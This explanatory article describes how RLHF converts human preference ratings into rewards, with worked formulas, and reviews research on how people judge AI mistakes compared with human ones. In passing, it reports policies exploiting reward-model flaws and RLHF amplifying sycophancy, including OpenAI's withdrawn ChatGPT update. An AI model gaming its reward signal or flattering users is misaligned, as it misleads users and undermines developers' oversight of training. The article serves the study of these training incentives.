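# How users' tolerance for AI errors shapes what feedback-based training optimises

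## How people's ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or score answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no exact test measures, such as helpfulness, tone, or how an assistant handles a question it cannot answer. Because the judgements come from people, the finished model depends partly on which mistakes people notice and how harshly they mark them down.

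### From one choice to a reward

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. RLHF researchers call the model in training the policy, and the term refers to this distribution over answers.

The developer samples two answers from the policy. Answer A gives the date as November 1869 without any caveat, while Answer B gives it as the late 1860s and advises the user to check. A rater, the person who judges answers for training, reads both and picks A. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

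A label gives an order but no amount. To get amounts, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that assigns each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A in 73% of comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, since only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

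The reward model produces these scores. In the classic design, it is a language model adapted to output one number for each prompt and answer. The developer adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. If A scores 1 higher than B, a rater who chooses A adds 0.31 to this loss and a rater who chooses B adds 1.31, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If raters chose A nine times in ten, the gap between the two scores would settle near 2.2.

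Nobody collects enough labels to cover every pair of answers. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the data are sparse compared with the breadth of what they are meant to represent. The reward model therefore has to generalise from features that preferred answers share, which may include length and formatting as well as accuracy.

Some newer reward models write out an assessment before they score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA researchers describe one that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It still learns from human judgements. For its predecessor, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained the reward model by rewarding it for matching the recorded rankings and scores.

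### Training the policy

Once the reward model is trained, the developer gives the policy prompts, scores its answers with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model scores these answers instead of human raters, its flaws can lead to high scores for reasons that no rater would endorse. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit such flaws, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable than the policy.

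The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers y. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_base. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and it equals zero when the probabilities haven't changed.

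This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write as

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x).

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr), and Z(x) rescales the results to add up to one. This follows from writing the objective in terms of π* as (1/β) · (log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)), which is largest when π equals π*.

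The number β controls how strongly the scores change the policy. At zero the policy stays as it was, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Many papers, including *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), use the opposite convention and put β in front of the penalty for departing from the original policy, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original.

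Suppose the two Suez answers are the only possible ones. The starting model gives A with probability 40% and B with 60%, and their rewards are 2 and 1. A's probability rises to 64% at β = 1 and to 93% at β = 3.

Together, the two formulas show how training can amplify a mild preference. Under Bradley-Terry, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. Training multiplies the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by that number raised to the power β. If raters favour A by 55 to 45 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, then with β = 10 the trained policy gives A about 88% of the time. This is the ideal case, in which the reward model fits the raters perfectly and training runs to its end. Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms only approximate it.

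Shapira and colleagues also show that training makes a trait, such as a polite tone or a warning to check the date, more common exactly when the starting model's answers with that trait have a higher average exp(βr) than its answers without it. The trait's frequency changes little if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it, because training reweights answers the model could already give. Optimisation therefore amplifies bias in the reward but does not create it. When the reward comes from people's comparisons, they trace systematic bias back to the people, though a reward model that fits its labels badly could add other biases.

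Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to raters' preference pairs without training a separate reward model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) presents this method as a use of the same objective.

### What raters fill in, and who they are

One common way to collect raters' judgements is the pairwise choice, in which the rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Many forms also let the rater indicate how much better it is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Lambert describes early work with an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and notes that the developers still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

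People using a numerical scale score one answer at a time, often from 1 to 5. Developers can turn these scores into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A thumbs up or down also rates a single answer, but with only two options, and some training methods can use these ratings without pairing them.

According to Lambert, training commonly uses rankings, while scores are more often kept as supplementary data. A ranking only compares answers with each other. When both answers contain mistakes, the rater still picks the less bad one, and it is labelled the winner.

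Raters are either paid workers or ordinary users. Paid workers follow written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Ordinary users vote or click while doing something else, and they judge answers to their own questions. A user who asks about the Suez Canal may already have a view on the answer, or may have no idea. A paid worker often judges a reply to someone else's question, though in some set-ups the worker also holds the conversation. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes the prompt should be barred from labelling the answers, to avoid teaching sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user.

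Ratings from both groups can train the same reward model. The training data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* combine HelpSteer3, a set of human-annotated comparisons, with votes by visitors to Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models. Developers also use clicks inside their own products. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an April 2025 update and began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

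### Human ratings in 2026

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, where software compares an answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into a reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks that can't be checked automatically.

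*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's account of its latest open models, shows how the sources fit together. During reinforcement learning, the company mixes checkable tasks with RLHF and sends each answer to the matching verifier or reward model. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it then trains several specialist models. The reasoning specialist gets its rewards from an AI judge that verifies maths and science answers and from tests that execute its code. The alignment specialist, responsible for chat quality, learns mainly through RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. The final model learns by imitating the specialists, and it imitates the alignment specialist on 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. Preferences therefore shape the limited part of the training that governs how the model talks to people.

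DeepSeek has moved further from human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company abandoned the conventional reward model, which requires extensive human annotation. The model itself uses rubrics to grade answers to hard-to-verify tasks, and DeepSeek says this needs only minimal human annotation. Cost is one motive for such a change. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and he expects teams to discard much of the early batches.

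Other large developers still collect human preferences, but disclose less about how they use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and separately states that Google trains AI models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. Neither company gives proportions. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that the use of rubrics in production systems is only partly documented. Outsiders can therefore only guess how much human judgements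 of errors influence any particular commercial model.

### Noticing an error and minding it

An error in an answer can affect a rating only by changing how the rater judges the answer. That effect depends on the detection rate, which is the share of errors of a given kind that raters notice, and on error tolerance. The less a rater's approval falls when they notice an error, the higher their error tolerance.

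Two diners are each charged for a drink they never ordered. One pays without reading the bill and leaves a good tip, though she would have walked out angry if she had noticed the charge. The other notices it, decides it isn't worth a fuss, and leaves the same tip. The owner, who sees only the tips, cannot tell whether a diner missed the error or tolerated it.

Preference labels also don't show whether raters missed an error or noticed it and didn't much mind. Suppose raters would like two answers equally if one didn't contain an error. If they notice the error 30% of the time and then lower the answer's score by a full point, the flawed answer wins 27% of the comparisons in which they notice it and half of the rest, or about 43% overall. If they notice it every time but lower the score by only 0.28, the flawed answer also wins about 43%. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn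 nearly the same penalty in both cases. More time or better sources would help raters who miss errors, but raters who notice errors and don't much mind need a reason to give them more weight.

A mistake thus affects a model's behaviour through several steps. A rater first has to notice it. A noticed mistake lowers approval by an amount that may depend on who made it, since people sometimes show algorithm aversion, judging a machine more severely than a person for the same mistake. The rating form reduces that reaction to a choice between answers, a number, or a thumbs up or down. The reward model extends the pattern in these ratings to answers that nobody rated, and policy training amplifies any resulting bias. A strong effect at one step can disappear at the next. For example, raters may detest fabricated quotations, but if they seldom check quotations, their ratings will do little to train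 the reward model to penalise fabricated ones.

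## How people judge AI mistakes compared with human mistakes

Before language models existed, psychologists studied whether people are less forgiving of machines than of other people. Early experiments asked participants to choose between a statistical formula's predictions and a human's. The results look contradictory, partly because some experiments measure trust before participants have seen a mistake and others measure it afterwards.

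### Before and after the first mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how seeing an algorithm err affects people's trust in it. In the first, 361 participants played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They used application data, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how real former students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

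The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned after each one how far off it was. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

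Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results, including its errors, chose it significantly less often than people who had not. They also had less confidence in it. Those who saw only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves or make them less willing to bet on their own predictions.

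Two of the experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it, although the humans' errors were almost twice as large. The same happened in another experiment, where 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Most people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Even those people chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment.

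Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after the same mistake. Part of the gap may simply reflect prior experience. People have known their own judgement for years, so they learn little about it from 15 results, but those results are all they know of a new model. When the human forecaster was a stranger, confidence in the human fell from 3.11 to 2.79 after people saw the results, a drop not much smaller than the model's, from 3.30 to 2.86.

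*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes a tighter comparison by Prahl and Van Swol. Participants made 14 forecasts about the management of surgical operations, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. Afterwards, participants reduced their reliance on the computer's advice more than on the person's. The two advisers had identical records, so a difference in performance cannot explain the result.

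Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and then guessed again. Their "weight on advice" was how far they moved towards that figure, so someone who went from 143 pounds to 153 moved 50% of the way. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way, and those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how a stranger would rate a potential date (38% against 26%).

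Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to favour human advice, but participants favoured the algorithm's. This preference weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

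The findings are compatible because participants in the advice experiments were not shown the adviser's errors. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 experiments, who had seen no errors either, also chose the algorithm more often than the human. People seem to start out trusting algorithms, at least for numerical estimates, and to lose some of that trust when they see mistakes. People who rate AI answers for a living have already seen many mistakes, so they have probably lost some of that initial trust.

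### Which tasks people trust to AI

The starting level of trust also depends on the task. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they think AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Coders rated each task on both conditions, and the researchers compared preferences across the ratings.

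People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and preferred humans when either failed (d = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.63). Here, d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* lists forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age among the tasks where people favour AI. They don't favour it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, although it does both at least as well as humans, because they want the judgement to take account of them as individuals. Logg and colleagues' matchmaking result is harder to classify because dating seems personal, but the participants were judging on a stranger's behalf.

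The analysis measures which adviser people prefer overall, not how far their approval falls after a mistake. It also relies on outside coders, who may see a task differently from the person it affects. A job applicant, for example, may find CV screening highly personal while the recruiter finds it routine. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that other dimensions matter besides capability and personalisation. The account implies a mixed reception for chatbots, because the same user may ask one to sort a list and to give advice about a marriage.

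### When the algorithm is the usual choice

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people judge any unusual method harshly, and that in most experiments the algorithm is the unusual one. To test this, they asked 594 people in the United States to read about a college reviewing how it screened applicants. Some read that human admissions officers were the conventional method, and others that an algorithm was. The text described the conventional method as ten years old, used by 85% of the field and essential to running the system.

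Participants then read about a test in which an officer or an algorithm had to identify, from 100 old applications, the 30 students who had later failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how much the continued use of the method worried them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. A second study, with 605 people, used the same design but described a loudspeaker factory where a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers.

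The table gives the average ratings from Tariq and colleagues, and the share of participants who still recommended the method that had erred.

| Scenario and convention | Severity, algorithm erred | Severity, human erred | Still recommended algorithm | Still recommended human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans usual | 5.01 | 4.23 | 10.8% | 55.5% |
| Admissions, algorithms usual | 4.91 | 4.60 | 19.3% | 18.0% |
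| Loudspeakers, humans usual | 5.36 | 4.68 | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms usual | 5.16 | 4.93 | 30.7% | 7.2% |

When humans conventionally handled admissions, people rated an algorithm's errors 0.78 points more severely than identical human errors. When algorithms conventionally handled them, the gap shrank to 0.31, mostly because people judged the human errors more harshly. Severity ratings rose by 0.37 for human errors and fell by only 0.10 for the algorithm's. In the loudspeaker study, the two shifts were closer in size.

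Recommendations changed much more than ratings did. When using humans was the convention, people were about five times as likely to stand by an admissions officer who made a mistake as by an algorithm that did. That difference disappeared when using algorithms was the convention, and in the loudspeaker study it reversed.

Participants could have had sensible reasons for standing by the convention. The scenarios said the whole system depended on the usual method, so replacing it would be disruptive, and participants could reasonably guess that such a widely used method works well. The recommendation question also offered only two options, so anyone who rejected the erring method had to endorse an untested alternative. The percentages therefore reflect what participants thought of the alternative as well as the mistake. The severity ratings are a better measure of error tolerance, and on those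 the algorithm still fared worse under both conventions.

### Why a machine's mistake might count for more

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's mistake surprises them more than a human's and reduces their trust more. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants accepted a missed cancer much more readily from a radiologist than from an AI system, because they felt that to err is human and that technology in healthcare should not make mistakes. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a Danish radiology department, whose staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI.

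The expectation of near-perfect performance explains less than it seems to about how people judge machines' mistakes. In their largest experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would themselves. The control group overestimated both, expecting about 30 from the model and 17 from themselves, when the true figures were 6 and 2. Participants also thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, even in groups that tended to bet against it, so they were not choosing the human in the hope of a perfect answer.

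*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) summarises two forecasting experiments in which people turned against an AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human forecaster. They did not turn against it merely because it did worse than they had expected of it, and the aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller.

Renier and colleagues had participants read about a man whom an algorithm had wrongly rejected for a job or a mortgage. Some read that the algorithm usually performs better than humans, and others that it performs equally well. The two groups did not differ in how acceptable they found the mistake. This result does not support the explanation based on expectations, though a sentence in a story may be too weak to change what people expect of machines.

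The evidence makes more sense if people demand near-perfection from AI. In a survey of 3,086 people in Germany, reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, respondents underestimated how often such algorithms err and were willing to accept even fewer errors than they estimated. The Swedish interviewees questioned the point of introducing AI if it could not work without mistakes. A new technology has to be justified in a way that the radiologist does not, so this demand resembles the preference for convention that Tariq and colleagues describe.

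Another explanation is that people expect humans to learn from their mistakes and formulas to repeat them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did rate humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but the researchers only measured this belief and did not manipulate it to see whether it affected choices. Renier and colleagues' participants also agreed more strongly that the algorithm should be improved (4.64 out of 5) than that the human should be trained (4.17), so they evidently thought somebody could fix the algorithm. Two of the Swedish interviewees raised a related and reasonable worry that a flawed system makes the same error everywhere it runs, whereas a radiologist may miss a few cancers in a day.

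The preference for convention, or status quo bias, has the most direct support, because judgements changed when Tariq and colleagues changed the convention. It explains only part of the difference, since a gap in severity remained when algorithms were the norm. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes aversion that comes from beliefs about ability from a plain dislike of choosing an algorithm. Either could explain the remaining gap. Tariq and colleagues' scenarios did not state how accurate the methods were overall, so participants may have made different assumptions about the human and the machine.

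### Which mistakes cost the most

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes made people more averse to an algorithm than equally wrong but less obvious ones did. This held for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. Increasing people's expertise weakened the aversion. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion in a direct replication of an influential earlier study.

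In both the estimation and the reasoning task, participants avoided another person after that person made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. This casts some doubt on the idea that people are especially intolerant of machines. Some apparent algorithm aversion may instead be a reaction to mistakes that make any adviser look incompetent.

The comparison mixes whether people notice a mistake with how well they tolerate it, so blatant mistakes may reduce trust more partly because people are more likely to notice them.

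*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors affected what people would pay to use an AI tool. The study showed 577 participants the tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The price was random, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so the best strategy was to bid what a try was worth to them.

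The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. More errors clearly made people less willing to pay, but the six-cent drop was modest. A try would have been worth 20 cents less after five errors than after one (25 cents rather than 45) if participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen and had cared only about the average payout. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may have kept all the bids low, but there was no sign of people abandoning the tool after a single mistake.

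Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. Average bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after easy-task errors. An exploratory analysis suggested that these errors might matter more to people who rarely or never follow content about AI.

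This need not conflict with the findings on blatant mistakes, because how easy a task is differs from how easy an error is to see. Participants in the diagram experiment learned whether each attempt had succeeded, for simple and complex diagrams alike. Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how recognisable the mistake was. Together, the experiments suggest that the visibility of an error counts against an AI tool more than the simplicity of the task it failed.

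The type of error also affects how people judge chatbots. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants considered a chatbot that had made a factual error, shown bias or hallucinated (made something up). They were significantly more willing to use the chatbot again after a factual error than after bias or a hallucination. About 18% called the factual error minor, and 12% blamed human error, such as an unclear question. Another 10% hoped the AI could learn, which suggests they were not convinced that machines never improve. However, the participants were imagining their reactions, and they were not asked to judge a human who had made the same errors.

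### When people are easier on the machine

People can judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a human's in some ways and more leniently in others. In Renier and colleagues' main analysis of 709 participants, people found a wrongful rejection less acceptable when an algorithm was responsible (2.59 out of 5) than when a human was (2.81). They also forgave the algorithm less and were readier to stop using it than to fire the human. Yet they blamed the human more (3.81 against 3.38) and held the human more accountable, so a study that measured only blame would have found people more lenient towards the algorithm. Blaming someone implies that they could have acted otherwise, and people may not think of software that way.

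Findings on emotional reactions are even less consistent. Renier and colleagues found slightly stronger negative feelings after an algorithm's mistake than after a human's. But in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, an experiment with 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was mild or severe. The difference shrank when participants attributed more experience to the AI. The effect in the larger study was small, so neither result is a good basis for predicting how angry a chatbot's mistake will make its user.

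Teachers in Greece deferred to AI even though they disliked it. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers marked a piece of student work that already carried a score of five out of ten. The score was always wrong, because some teachers marked work that deserved an eight and others marked work that deserved a two. A checklist showed which parts of the answer were correct. The score was attributed to either an AI system or a colleague.

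When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI corrected it less, and their final marks ended up 22% further from the right one. The researchers attribute this to harsh marks making the AI look rigorous. When the score was too generous, its source made no statistically significant difference. The same teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. Their stated distrust of AI was therefore a poor predictor of how they handled its errors.

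Who is judging also makes a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identify targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets matched their trust in the algorithm to its merits better than comparable members of the public did. Military training is a plausible reason, but the study's design cannot rule out other differences between the groups.

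People also want more accuracy from AI at work than in private life. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, analysed the answers of 170 people who had rated the importance of accuracy in the AI tools they use. Accuracy was extremely important to 24.1% for work and to 8.8% for private life, and either very or extremely important to 67.0% and 32.9%. Respondents decided for themselves what "accurate" meant, and they reported what they want, which can differ from what they do, as the Greek teachers show. But the results give a reason to doubt that any user has one fixed level of error tolerance.

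### From forecasting formulas to chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from systems other than chatbots. Dietvorst and colleagues used statistical models, and Logg and colleagues mostly used averages of human guesses labelled "algorithm". Tariq and colleagues and Renier and colleagues described imaginary systems for admissions, quality control, hiring and lending. Anthis and colleagues tested a generative tool that draws diagrams, but they note that much of the literature concerns conventional tools and that it is unclear how far it extends to modern AI. There is less evidence on language models. *Who's Sorry Now* covers imagined chatbot errors without a human comparison, and Müller-Trede and colleagues compared reactions to a language model and a person in one of their four experiments.

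People trust and use a system less after seeing it make errors. This finding generalises best, having appeared with statistical models, a diagram generator and a language model. It is much less certain that people also penalise a system for being a machine. This extra penalty is common in scenarios where humans normally do the job, but it shrinks or reverses depending on whether a human or a machine usually does the job and what question participants are asked. Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that people avoided a human who made errors much as they avoided a language model that did. Results from Tariq and colleagues suggest that if people come to see chatbots as the usual source of answers, they will be more willing to keep using them after mistakes than to excuse the mistakes.

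The older experiments also made errors unusually easy to see. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after every practice forecast, which made the size of the model's error obvious. A person reading a chatbot's answer rarely gets such a correction.

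## What a preference label keeps of these judgements

RLHF raters usually choose between two AI answers, often from the same model. Most experiments on algorithm aversion compare a machine with a person, so their results may not apply to these choices. A rater who resents AI answers in general still has to pick one of the two.

### A penalty on every answer and a penalty on errors

Suppose a rater's approval of an answer follows the formula

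approval = value − w × (noticed errors) − c.

The value is what the answer would be worth to the rater if it had no errors. The weight w is how much approval the rater deducts for each error they notice, so a rater with low error tolerance has a high w. The rater also deducts a fixed amount, c, because the answer came from an AI, even if the answer is perfect.

A user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. A rich answer explains several methods and why they work, but it gets one quantity wrong and the rater notices. Its value is 2. A thin answer recommends one method without any mistake, and its value is 0.8. The difference in approval is

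(2 − w − c) − (0.8 − c) = 1.2 − w.

The penalty c has dropped out. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into the probability that the rater picks the rich answer.

| w | c | Approval of rich answer | Approval of thin answer | Rich answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 31% |

Raising c by one point lowers both approvals by one point, so the choice stays the same. As w rises from 1 to 2, the choice switches to the thin answer at w = 1.2.

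The flat penalty has no effect on policy training either. If every answer to a prompt loses the same amount c, training multiplies each answer's probability by the same extra factor, exp(−βc), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states both results in general form: two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The penalty can therefore vary between prompts without changing either result. A rater may dislike AI condolence letters far more than AI spreadsheet formulas, but this does not affect which of two letters or which of two formulas the rater prefers.

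Training amplifies the effect of w. If the starting model gives the two carpet answers equally often, then at β = 3 the trained policy gives the rich one 65% of the time when w is 1 and 8% of the time when w is 2.

This result depends on approval being a simple sum. A rater who thinks all AI answers are worthless might stop reading carefully and choose almost at random, which would shrink the differences between rewards. A form that lets raters reject both answers would also record some of the flat penalty.

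### What people do when a label says "AI"

Experiments that show people the same text under different labels can separate c from w, as long as only some of the texts contain errors. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) ran one with 505 people in the United States. Each participant rated the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5, and half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. One group read that a human had written the comments, another that an AI had, and two that a human and an AI had worked together. A fifth group saw no label.

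People rated sound comments about the same under every label, at 3.84 on average, whereas a flat penalty would have lowered those ratings under the AI label. The labels changed only the ratings of the fallacies, which averaged 3.35 when people thought a human had written them and 2.53 when they thought an AI had. A fallacy therefore lowered the rating by about half a point for a human and about 1.3 points for an AI, which is a difference in w rather than c.

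The unlabelled comments complicate this reading because their fallacies averaged 2.40, slightly below the AI figure. The human label therefore seems to have made people more lenient, and the AI label did not make them harsher than usual. People who believed a human was the main author also spent about three minutes less on the task, so they may have missed fallacies rather than forgiven them. Raters who know that both answers come from an AI would have no human name to reassure them.

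Attitudes to AI can also affect how many errors people notice. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those with a more favourable view of AI let more of its mistakes through and were less accurate. This comparison covers fewer than half of the annotators, because the rest did not answer the survey about their attitudes. The finding matters for training because the errors a person notices, like w, do not cancel when two answers are compared.

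The evidence for a flat penalty is mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a large, nationally representative UK experiment in which AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on judgements of accuracy among 1,601 Americans who read messages about public policy, even though nearly all of those who saw an authorship label believed it. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a very short story and found that the label did not systematically change average evaluations, though it did change how long people thought the story had taken to write.

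Personal writing seems to provoke more resistance to AI use. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to judge the author of a text, then told them how much of it AI had supposedly generated or edited. Trust in the author and ratings of the author's competence generally fell, especially for social and interpersonal writing, though people who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Some of the drop may reflect doubts about the sincerity of a person who had used AI, and a chatbot's user is not judging such a person. Even if the user did penalise AI letters more than AI reports, the penalty would cancel out when they compared two AI letters.

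### When one answer has a human author

The flat penalty returns if a developer asks raters to compare a model's answer with a human-written one and the raters know which is which. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements from crowdworkers who compared human texts with the output of three language models on three tasks: rephrasing encyclopaedia paragraphs, summarising news and writing persuasively. In the rephrasing task, 48.8% preferred the human text when neither text had an authorship label. That rose to 64.8% with correct labels and fell to 31.6% when the researchers swapped the labels. The other tasks gave similar results.

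A flat penalty of about 0.7 would produce both shifts, and an AI answer just as good as a human one would then win only a third of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favour whatever distinguishes human text from AI text, whether or not it improves the answer. Zhu and colleagues warn that RLHF could train models to match such biased expectations. Hiding the labels removes most of the problem, since the crowdworkers misidentified the human text in 43% to 50% of cases.

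AI judges can have the same bias. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells the same incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4 had written the other. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped, a gap of 13.7 percentage points. The AI judges chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a gap of 34.3 points. These gaps correspond to a flat penalty of about 0.3 for people and 0.7 for the models.

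Queneau's fame could explain part of the human result, because the labels named him, but not the models' bias, which remained when Haverals and Martin used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the gap was still 25.8 points.

One of the styles bans the letter "e", which makes errors easy to check. GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. The AI judges chose this flawed passage in 11 of 38 runs when the label was correct and in 23 of 36 when it named a human author. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the correct one (12 of 31). The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious broken rule can matter more to people than the supposed author does.

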